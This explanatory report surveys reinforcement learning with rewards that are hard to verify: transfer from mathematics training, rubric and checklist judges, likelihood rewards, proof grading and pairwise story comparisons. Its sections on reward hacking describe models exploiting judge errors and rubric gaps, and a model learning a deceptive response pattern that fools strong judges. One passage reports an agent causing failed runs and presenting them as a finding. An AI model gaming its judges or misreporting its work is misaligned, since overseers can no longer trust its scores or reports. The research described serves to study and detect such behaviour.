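Practice on checkable problems might still teach a model habits that help elsewhere. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found encouraging results in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one through GRPO with a reward for the right answer and two through SFT on correct solutions by a larger Qwen model. The larger model wrote its solutions with thinking mode on for one SFT copy and off for the other.

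The researchers then used four tests that need little reasoning, covering conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and recognising false information. The average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% after RL but fell to 21.1% and 29.0% after the two kinds of SFT. On a planning test, RL raised the score from 10.7% to 65.4%, and SFT raised it slightly more, to about 69%. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between RL and SFT when they compared more than 20 existing models.

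However, about 60% of RL's gain on the four tests came from the conversation test, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The starting model had not learned to answer questions in conversation, so some of the improvement may be in how it answers.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion. They compared 18 models with their pre-RL versions on 16 tests of mathematics, programming, and subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects each model had practised and fell by 3.19 points in the others. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other subjects.

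Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained three copies of a small distilled DeepSeek model on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on other, less structured subjects. Training on mathematics improved performance in programming, and vice versa, but neither improved performance in law, finance or medicine. Training on the less structured subjects did improve performance in mathematics and programming.

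The two studies may disagree partly because they started with different models. Huan and colleagues began their controlled experiment with a base model that had much to learn about answering questions, while Hu and colleagues used models that could already follow basic instructions. Both studies also scored every test by accuracy. Even their questions about law or conversation have right answers, so neither study shows whether a model gets better at problems without right answers.

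### Separating the questions from the reward

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts with the same RL algorithm in each run, and varied the type of prompt and the source of the reward separately. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model that was not given reference answers.

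AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test a model's answers to open-ended requests. Both measure how often a judging model prefers those answers to a comparison model's, and AlpacaEval also corrects for answer length.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval, programming (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
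| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier clearly improved responses to open-ended requests. The gain was 45% as large as the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval, and 71% as large on Arena-Hard. But the benefit levelled off. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

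The choice of reward mattered more when the prompts allowed a wider range of good answers. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts and 12.7 points with prompts from many subjects. Chat training also improved mathematics and programming about as much as mathematics training did, although training with a verifier was still slightly better on the hardest competition problems.

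The order of training also mattered. When mathematics training with a verifier came after chat training, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, while the Arena-Hard score barely changed. Training on checkable problems can apparently undo some of what a model has learned about open-ended ones.

A reward model and a judge may be biased toward the same kinds of answers, which would inflate the scores of models trained with that reward model. With a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chat training still beat mathematics training, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter model. However, no people graded the answers. The tests also used only single replies with thinking mode off, and covered short pieces of writing and advice rather than research projects that last for days.

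These studies also provide little evidence about whether training makes answers less varied. Yin and colleagues found that the trained models beat the base model on 90 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 32, so there was no sign of a narrower range. But 32 attempts may be too few to show one, because in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues the base model sometimes needed hundreds to overtake the trained model. The question is harder to answer for open-ended requests because the AlpacaEval score uses one reply per request, so a model that gave every essay the same structure could score as well as one with many styles.

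### Proofs and office work in late 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of several major open problems. In November, AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that the news alarmed many in the industry. The problem was extraordinarily hard, but mathematicians had already chosen the question and stated it exactly.

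The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and that a person who submitted the same work would have had to revise it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

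Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in November. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to grade themselves would not have helped. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

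This result looks somewhat worse than it is because Epoch left out some work that models can already do. It had removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reports progress both on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that are hard to score. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

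Models started from a low level on those tasks. When they designed new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Perhaps a design can now meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would use.

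The trend is similar for freelance work. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an AI system's work on a real project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models succeed on substantially more projects than their predecessors. So models are improving even at work that only people can judge, though this progress is harder to measure.

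### Competing explanations for the gap

Lack of feedback may explain why models do worse at research plans than at proofs. In a study of whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily verify answers. But developers also have commercial reasons to focus on programming. Anson Ho's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) counts about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States, with median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. More effort and money could produce the same pattern even if all the work were equally easy to check.

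Models may also fail at such tasks because they lack context. Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite one of Ho's own articles from the original data, then gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. The result still had so many small errors that Ho would have preferred to start again. Ho thought the model often struggled less with the writing itself than with data analysis, graphs and knowing too little about the author's preferences. It had only some past articles and the comments to learn those preferences from, while an employee would learn them over months.

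Models also fail at work that is easy to check. In another of Ho's tests, an agent had to copy a finished article from one website to another. It transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. Comparing the two pages would reveal the error, so the lack of a possible check can't explain it. OpenAI's figures for its own research staff are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Tests can check much of this programming.

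Longer tasks are harder because errors accumulate, but length is hard to separate from messiness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and Google, using data from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The length of task that models complete 80% of the time, as estimated from benchmarks, was 33 times the length in OpenAI's real work and 41 times the length in Google's. If length were the only obstacle, models should do about as well on a four-hour task at work as on a four-hour benchmark task. Naam attributes the difference to real work being messier, which could include missing context as well as unclear goals.

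Stricter grading explains part of Epoch's result. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently, it will meet all 20 in only 36% of attempts. So a model could be good at nearly every part of a job and still usually fall short of the full standard. But the two best models in the October round met only 65% of the criteria on average, so strict grading can't be the whole explanation.

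We can't tell from these scores how the companies trained their models. GPT-6.2 Astra may have practiced on many graded research plans or none, so its weakness at them doesn't show that it lacked feedback. The experiment by Yin and colleagues is better evidence because they controlled the training. They used the same questions from many subjects and changed only the reward, which raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.1% to 47.8%. Feedback on more than the final answer therefore does help with short open-ended requests. None of the three transfer studies included the same comparison on research plans, where missing context and long tasks might matter more.

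## What can stand in for a verified answer?

When answers are hard to verify, developers can still train a model on a score that estimates their quality. Another language model usually assigns this score, and developers make judging easier by giving it a list of criteria, a reference answer or a second attempt for comparison. The score is useful only if it still tracks quality after hundreds of training updates have raised it.

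### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A rubric breaks the question of whether an answer is good into narrower questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. Each criterion has a weight: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 if it describes a pitfall to avoid. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and

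reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Suppose a model answers the earlier request about falling bus use with a plan to test fares and timetables as possible causes.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the plan meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at least two possible causes | 1.0 | Yes |
| Compares the town with similar towns | 0.7 | No |
| Gives a schedule for the work | 0.3 | Yes |
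| Avoids assuming the cause in advance | 0.9 | Yes |

The plan earns 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. A plan that assumes the cause but meets the other three criteria earns 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. GRPO can therefore learn from a group of plans even if none of them is perfect. But if the judge mistakes a passing mention of another town for a comparison, the first plan's reward rises to 1 even though the plan is no better.

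Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge all the criteria and asking for a single score out of 10, which worked best overall. They used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 health conversations from HealthBench, which includes grading criteria written by doctors, and tested the model on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used to score training answers | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
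| Only the question and the answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Criteria alone added about 8 points, and basing them on a reference answer added another 4. However, HealthBench grades answers against rubrics, which favours models trained with rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

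*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing on IFEval, where a program can check whether a response follows the instructions. For training, the researchers turned each instruction into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items a judge accepted. In their example, a user asks for two mystery novels in a numbered list, with authors, reasons and a set closing phrase. A response that leaves out the authors meets four of the five requirements and earns a reward of 0.8.

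The model, Cohere's Command R7B, scored 73.9% before training. Training with the program's own checks as the reward raised this to 88.9%. The table shows the results for judges of two sizes.

| Reward | 20-billion-parameter judge (%) | 120-billion-parameter judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 80.8 | 85.6 |
| Share of checklist items accepted | 84.2 | 85.0 |

Partial credit on a checklist beat an overall verdict only with the smaller judge. This may be because the smaller judge was worse than the larger one at overall verdicts but about as good at checking single requirements. When giving an overall verdict, the smaller judge accepted 47.7% of fully correct responses and 33.8% of the others, a gap of 14 percentage points. The larger judge's gap was 26 points. On single requirements, the smaller judge accepted 87.3% of those the response met and 28.3% of those it didn't, a gap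 of 59 points, and the larger judge's gap was about the same.

The checklist's advantage is smaller for near misses. With the smaller judge's error rates, a response that meets four of five requirements earns on average

0.8 × 0.873 + 0.2 × 0.283 = 0.755,

only 0.12 less than a fully correct one. But averaging five judgements also reduces the noise. If the judge's mistakes on the five items are independent, a correct response's score typically varies by about 0.15, compared with 0.50 for a single verdict. Dash and colleagues prove that a checklist gives a more accurate update when this reduction in noise outweighs the undeserved credit for incomplete responses. Adding items doesn't help if the judge always overlooks the same omission.

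The criteria mattered as much as the judge. After 200 training steps with the smaller judge, the model scored 75.1% with checklists written by Command R7B and 82.4% with checklists written by DeepSeek-R1. It scored 85.9% with the true list of requirements, which nobody has for an open-ended request.

### How models exploit judges

A model can raise its rubric score by exploiting either the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured each separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

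The researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

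Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that weren't in the answer, or treated a related topic as the exact point required.

A better judge did not make up for the rubrics' flaws. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalised false or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. This imbalance may explain the changes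 in the answers, but the evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with different weights.

*Rubric as Reward* describes a similar trade-off in logic problems. Its rubric combined three criteria that a program could check, such as the validity of each step, with two that needed judgement, such as whether the reasoning was complete. RL improved results on the checkable criteria but worsened them on the others. Accuracy reached 51.8%, 6.6 points above the baseline, a gain of only about 11 problems out of the 166 in the test set.

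A model doesn't find every weakness in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge and tracks whether models learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such experiment, models exploited six of the eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. Models took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task.

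### Stronger judges and warning signs

More accurate judges help train better models. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly predicts how well it will work in training. In another study, a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but produced better models when used in training.

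In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper difference between testing a judge and training with it. They treated gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. Some reasoned in writing before giving a score, and others gave only the score. After this training, the two types agreed with the gold judge to a fairly similar degree.

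In RL, models trained with judges that gave only a score showed the usual over-optimization, in which the training judge's scores rise and the gold judge's fall. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the gold judge too, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that these models had learned a deceptive pattern of response that fooled it. The pattern also fooled GPT-4.1 as the judge of a creative-writing benchmark, where a modified Llama-3.1-8B beat the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

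This weakens a common test for reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, grades a model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap between their scores grows, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge's errors. A judge that always scores slightly too high doesn't affect the test, because its bias doesn't widen the gap. But the test can't detect the model exploiting an error that both judges make. Larger panels may help less than their size suggests, since Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges overlap so much in their mistakes that they are equivalent to about two independent judges.

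Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The measure takes little compute, but the evidence for it comes from the same experiments in which the researchers first noticed it, so it needs testing on runs where a model's answers fool its judges more thoroughly.

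### Comparing with a reference answer

Many questions have a known answer that can be worded in many ways, so a program can't reliably match responses to it. A judge with the reference answer only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, while a judge without it has to look for a mistake in the reasoning.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, tested this on university exam questions from at least 48 subjects, including law, medicine and economics. They removed the multiple-choice options so that models had to write their own answers. By their count, fixed rules could verify only 45.4% of these answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B using RL, with rewards from either a 7-billion-parameter judge or a rule that checked whether the answer contained the reference text.

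| Training questions | Rule (% correct on the test) | Judge with reference (% correct on the test) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

More training with the rule made the model worse, while training with the judge kept improving it. Su and colleagues had trained the judge to imitate a larger Qwen model that also graded the test, so some of the judge's mistakes could have counted as correct. But the larger model agreed closely with GPT-4o on a sample of answers, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

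A developer can also use a reference answer without a judge. The model writes its reasoning, and the developer then measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. Good reasoning should make the right answer more likely. If the reference answer has a probability of 20% after one piece of reasoning and 60% after another, the second gets a higher reward.

Long answers cause a numerical problem. If each of the 200 tokens in a reference has a probability of 0.50, the whole reference has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A trace that raises each token's probability to 0.51 makes the reference 52 times as likely, but the reward is still practically zero. Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward solves this, because the reward then rises from −138.6 to −134.7, a difference large enough to learn from.

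The reference's wording can also distort the score. Suppose a reference has five tokens, and the model gives four of them a probability of 0.9 but would normally use a synonym for the fifth. If the fifth token's probability is 0.1, the geometric mean of all five is 0.58. If it is 0.01, the geometric mean falls to 0.37, although the reasoning may be just as good. The ordinary average falls only from 0.74 to 0.72, which is why *RLPR* (2025) uses it. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), RLPR also subtracts the reference's score without the trace, so the reward depends on what the reasoning added.

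*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. In mathematics, the logarithmic reward worked about as well as checking the answer when the model always chose the most likely next token. Under that condition, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 56.8% on MATH with the logarithmic reward and 55.9% with right-or-wrong rewards. When it sampled tokens at random, as is usual, it did much worse with the logarithmic reward, scoring 44.2% compared with 55.4% for right-or-wrong rewards.

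The method failed to teach reasoning for long answers. On written proofs, Qwen's traces shrank from 226 tokens to 5, including formatting, and Llama's from 474 to 9. The models then predicted the reference proofs no better than models trained by SFT with no reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the traces long by penalising short ones, but this made the predictions worse. They don't know the full cause. Before training, shorter traces tended to go with better predictions, which may have started the shortening. They note that an earlier study with about ten times as much training eventually beat SFT on long answers, so more computation might help.

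### Grading proofs and translating them

A proof has no final answer to compare, and a correct proof may look nothing like the reference proof. DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, uses a model trained to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. The grader lists a proof's faults and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. A grader could give the right score but list faults that don't exist, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real.

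In DeepSeekMath-V2, the model that writes the proofs also grades them, and part of its reward depends on how accurate its grades are. This encourages it to find and fix errors before it submits a proof. The model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But the reward still depends on a model's judgment, so a flawed proof receives full credit if the writer and the graders both miss its errors.

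Lean makes the check exact, as long as someone translates the problem correctly. For example, a − b + b = a holds for all natural numbers under ordinary subtraction. But in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so with a = 3 and b = 5 the left side is 0 + 5 = 5 instead of 3. A literal translation is therefore false, so a model can't earn a reward by proving it.

Training can work despite some translation errors. The system that Gupta and Joshi describe, which uses Lean to confirm a model's most common answer, worked about as well as reference answers even though 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong. But translation is impossible when nobody can state the problem exactly, as with the study of bus passengers.

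### Comparing a model's own attempts

Choosing the better of two stories may be easier for a judge than scoring each out of ten. GRPO only requires information about which attempts are better than others, so comparisons suit it well. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons to train Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. The judge was a copy of Qwen3-4B that stayed fixed during training. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories and the judge compared every pair. A story that beat five of the other seven received a reward of 5/7.

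The judge scored stories on one criterion at first, such as plot coherence, and the researchers added another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion carried half the weight, and the older ones shared the rest. The researchers chose this pace because when they trained models on a single criterion, overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell, even as the score on that criterion kept rising.

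Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than most in this area because people did the judging. But the model started from a low level. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, its win rate against the larger Qwen3-14B rose from 1.8% to 27.9%.

On a fiction benchmark that GPT-5.2 judged, the two parts of the method contributed unequally:

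| Training method | Win rate against the original model (%) |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, all criteria from the start | 57.5 |
| Separate scores, criteria added in turn | 55.7 |
| Comparisons, all criteria from the start | 69.6 |
| Comparisons, criteria added in turn | 73.9 |

Comparisons accounted for most of the gain. Adding criteria in turn seems to have helped mainly by keeping the stories varied, which let the model keep improving for more than 1,000 steps. Comparisons mattered less on HealthBench, probably because criteria about medical content are easier to judge one answer at a time. There, adding criteria in turn gave a 13.4% improvement with separate scores and 14.6% with comparisons.

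Comparing stories in pairs has two drawbacks. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 28 per criterion for eight stories to 120 for sixteen. The average reward in a group is also always one half, because every win is another story's loss, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the stories are improving.

Keeping the judge fixed was important. Dash and colleagues trained one model to write and judge responses at the same time. The model could raise its reward either by writing better responses or by accepting more of them, and training did not favour one over the other. The model drifted towards answering yes to every checklist item, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

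To prevent this, they also trained the model as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. They collected up to eight votes per item and penalised the model for accepting items in responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a small gain. It required labelled examples, so the model was not really teaching itself to judge.

### Waiting for the result, or simulating it

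For some open-ended work, later events show whether it was good. A developer who can't wait two years for the outcome of each attempt could divide a long project into stages and have a judge grade each one. Motwani and colleagues propose this for research tasks. The model would first practise only finding sources, then finding and combining them, and then writing the whole report, with new criteria at each stage. They have not tested the proposal, and the rewards would still come from a judge.

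A simulator gives results much faster. If it contained a model of the town's commuters, an AI system could try thousands of bus timetables and earn a reward for each simulated passenger. But if the simulated commuters, unlike real ones, don't mind changing buses, training will favour timetables that make passengers change often. Through RL, the system would learn to exploit an error in the simulator just as it learns to exploit an error in a judge.

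Past events avoid both the wait and the simulator. A developer can show a model the information available in one year, ask for a forecast, and score it against what happened next. If the model gives an event a probability p, a suitable reward is

1 − (p − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 1 earns only 0.70. The model therefore does best by giving its honest estimate, even though luck affects each result.

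This reward is verifiable, provided the outcome isn't in the model's pretraining data. However, it can be used to grade only predictions, not plans, because records show how many people took the bus after the town raised fares, but not how many would have done so under a plan that nobody tried.

### Is judging easier than solving?

Training with a model judge assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a reader can evaluate a story without searching through the enormous number of other stories the writer could have written. Similarly, the earlier integral takes some ingenuity to solve, but its answer can be checked in one line.

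Motwani and colleagues turn this idea into a quantity they can measure. A model writes N answers and picks the one it considers best. The generation–verification gap is

(average quality of the answer it picks) − (average quality of a single answer).

If one story deserves a 6 and another a 4, choosing between them at random gives an average score of 5. A judge that picks the better story 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4, which is 0.4 higher than random choice. A judge no better than a coin toss also averages 5.

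The gap exists in fiction writing. When Qwen3 models wrote several stories and picked one, GPT-5.2 judged the picks better than stories the models had written in a single try. The advantage appeared with two attempts, grew with more, and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. The later RL gains suggest that a model can use its ability to pick better stories to improve its writing.

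When a hard problem has no reference answer, judging a solution can be about as difficult as finding one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that judges recognise correct answers less often as problems get harder, and that stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

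Suppose this judge graded a strong model's answers to the hardest problems and both error rates applied. The judge would accept 51% of the correct answers and 83% of the wrong ones, so J, the difference between these rates, would be 0.51 − 0.83 = −0.32. Training would then make correct answers rarer. The two figures may not hold for the same set of answers, so this only illustrates how a judge that works early in training could become harmful as the model improves.

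Even where judging an answer is easier than producing one, that holds for ordinary answers, while RL favours the answers that the judge overrates. Liu and colleagues found deceptive responses from a model far weaker than the judges it fooled. The model only had to find one kind of response that the judges consistently overrated, and it had as many as 1,200 training steps to do so.
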